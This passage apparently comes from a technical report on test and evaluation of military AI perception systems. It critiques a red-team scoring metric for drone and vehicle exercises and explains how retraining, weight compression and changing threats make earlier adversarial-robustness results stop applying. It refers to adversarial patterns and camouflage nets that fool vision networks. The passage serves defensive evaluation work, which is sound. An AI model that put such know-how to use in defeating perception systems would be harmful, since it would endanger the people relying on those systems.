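| Drone, strong attack | 72% failure | 80% success | 0.90 | 1.58 | 0.63 |

A stronger attack on the vehicle raises R, the red team's score, as it should, but it also lowers 1/R, which is supposed to measure risk. A stronger attack on the drone raises 1/R but lowers R, so a red team trying to raise its score would do better with a weaker attack. As written, 1/R can't serve as a risk measure across both exercises.

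A further problem is that a quick, cheap attack lowers 1/R in both exercises, even though it is more worrying than a slow, expensive one that does the same damage. More charitably, 1/R could be read as the risk that remains unknown, since an effective red team leaves fewer weaknesses undiscovered. It would then measure the owner's ignorance rather than the danger from an enemy, and the drone's score would still fall as the attacks got stronger.

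Dividing the drone's success rate under attack by its normal success rate would make P change in the same direction in both exercises. The drone's values would become 60/80 = 0.75 and 28/80 = 0.35. R would then rise with every improvement in the attack, so R, not 1/R, would be the measure of the danger.

Even then, R would not be a probability and would depend on weights that somebody has to choose. It can also improve even if the attacks do just as much damage. With the vehicle's P fixed at 0.40, cutting T and C from 0.5 to 0.3 raises R from 2.14 to 3.00, which exactly meets the programme's goal of a 40 per cent improvement.

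The raw counts would be far more useful to an engineer than the score. If a drone's success rate drops from 80 to 60 per cent, the red team has stopped a quarter of the missions that would otherwise have succeeded. That quarter is an estimate of P_K against an active enemy, provided the attacks and the ordinary failures are independent. If the testers also logged every hit, they could factor the estimate into P_H and P_K|H. For the vehicle, they would also need to count failed missions, because an attack that hides obstacles might not change the vehicle's speed until it crashes.

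### When earlier results stop applying

Manual 5000.101 warns that several training runs with identical inputs can produce different models. A retrained network may make fewer mistakes overall but still make some that the old one did not.

Retraining can also change P_K|H, even though the cross-check and fallback stay the same. Suppose 100 delivered false inputs cause 25 hits on the old network. Twenty involve moving vehicles, where the check catches 95 per cent, and five involve stationary ones, where it catches 20 per cent. The average catch rate is 80 per cent and the vulnerability is 0.18. If retraining removes only 15 of the hits on moving vehicles, the check catches 57.5 per cent of the remaining ten hits, and vulnerability rises to 0.27, well over the limit of 0.16. The drone is safer overall because it suffers 60 per cent fewer hits, but the vulnerability measured on the old network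 would be much too low for the new one.

Compression has a similar effect. To fit a network onto a small onboard computer, engineers often store its weights with fewer digits or remove the least important ones. This shifts the network's outputs slightly, which matters most for inputs close to a decision threshold, which may well include adversarial inputs. If 100 of 10,000 test images contain an adversarial pattern, compression could make the network wrong on half of them while lowering overall accuracy by only half a percentage point. Manual 5000.101 tells evaluators to consider such effects when a model moves to different hardware. The simplest precaution is to run the final tests on the compressed network that the platform will use.

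When the threat changes, the old measurements are still correct but less relevant. If the enemy switches from printed patterns to nets, the result for patterns still holds, but the drone's owner has no result for nets. The changes that call for a reassessment under Manual 5000.103 include new attack methods, emerging threat capabilities, software releases, new components, and changes in the supply chain or the mission.

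Some evidence remains valid after the network is retrained. Measurements of how much of a pattern reaches the network through the lens still apply if the camera and preprocessing stay the same. The fallback mode's failure rate still applies if its software and sensors haven't changed and hits occur at similar points in the mission. But testers can't count ten hits on the old network and eight on the new one as 18 hits on the new one.

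Retesting is also one of eight testable requirements in FAIREST, SERC's framework for AI resilience. The others are detecting degradation, finding its root cause, response, evaluation, operator confidence, operator readiness and assurance that the response is carried out. Several match terms in the drone's estimate, such as the cross-check's catch rate. Finding the root cause is a useful addition, because an owner who mistakes a new kind of net for fog won't know that the old results no longer apply.

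Manual 5000.101 also calls for testers to support monitoring in service, so that the owner notices when incoming data drift from the model's training data, and to support a return to an earlier version or a safer mode if problems appear. An earlier version can still fail, even with a full set of test results. For example, if the supplier retrained the drone's network because the enemy had changed its camouflage, the new camouflage would still defeat the earlier version.
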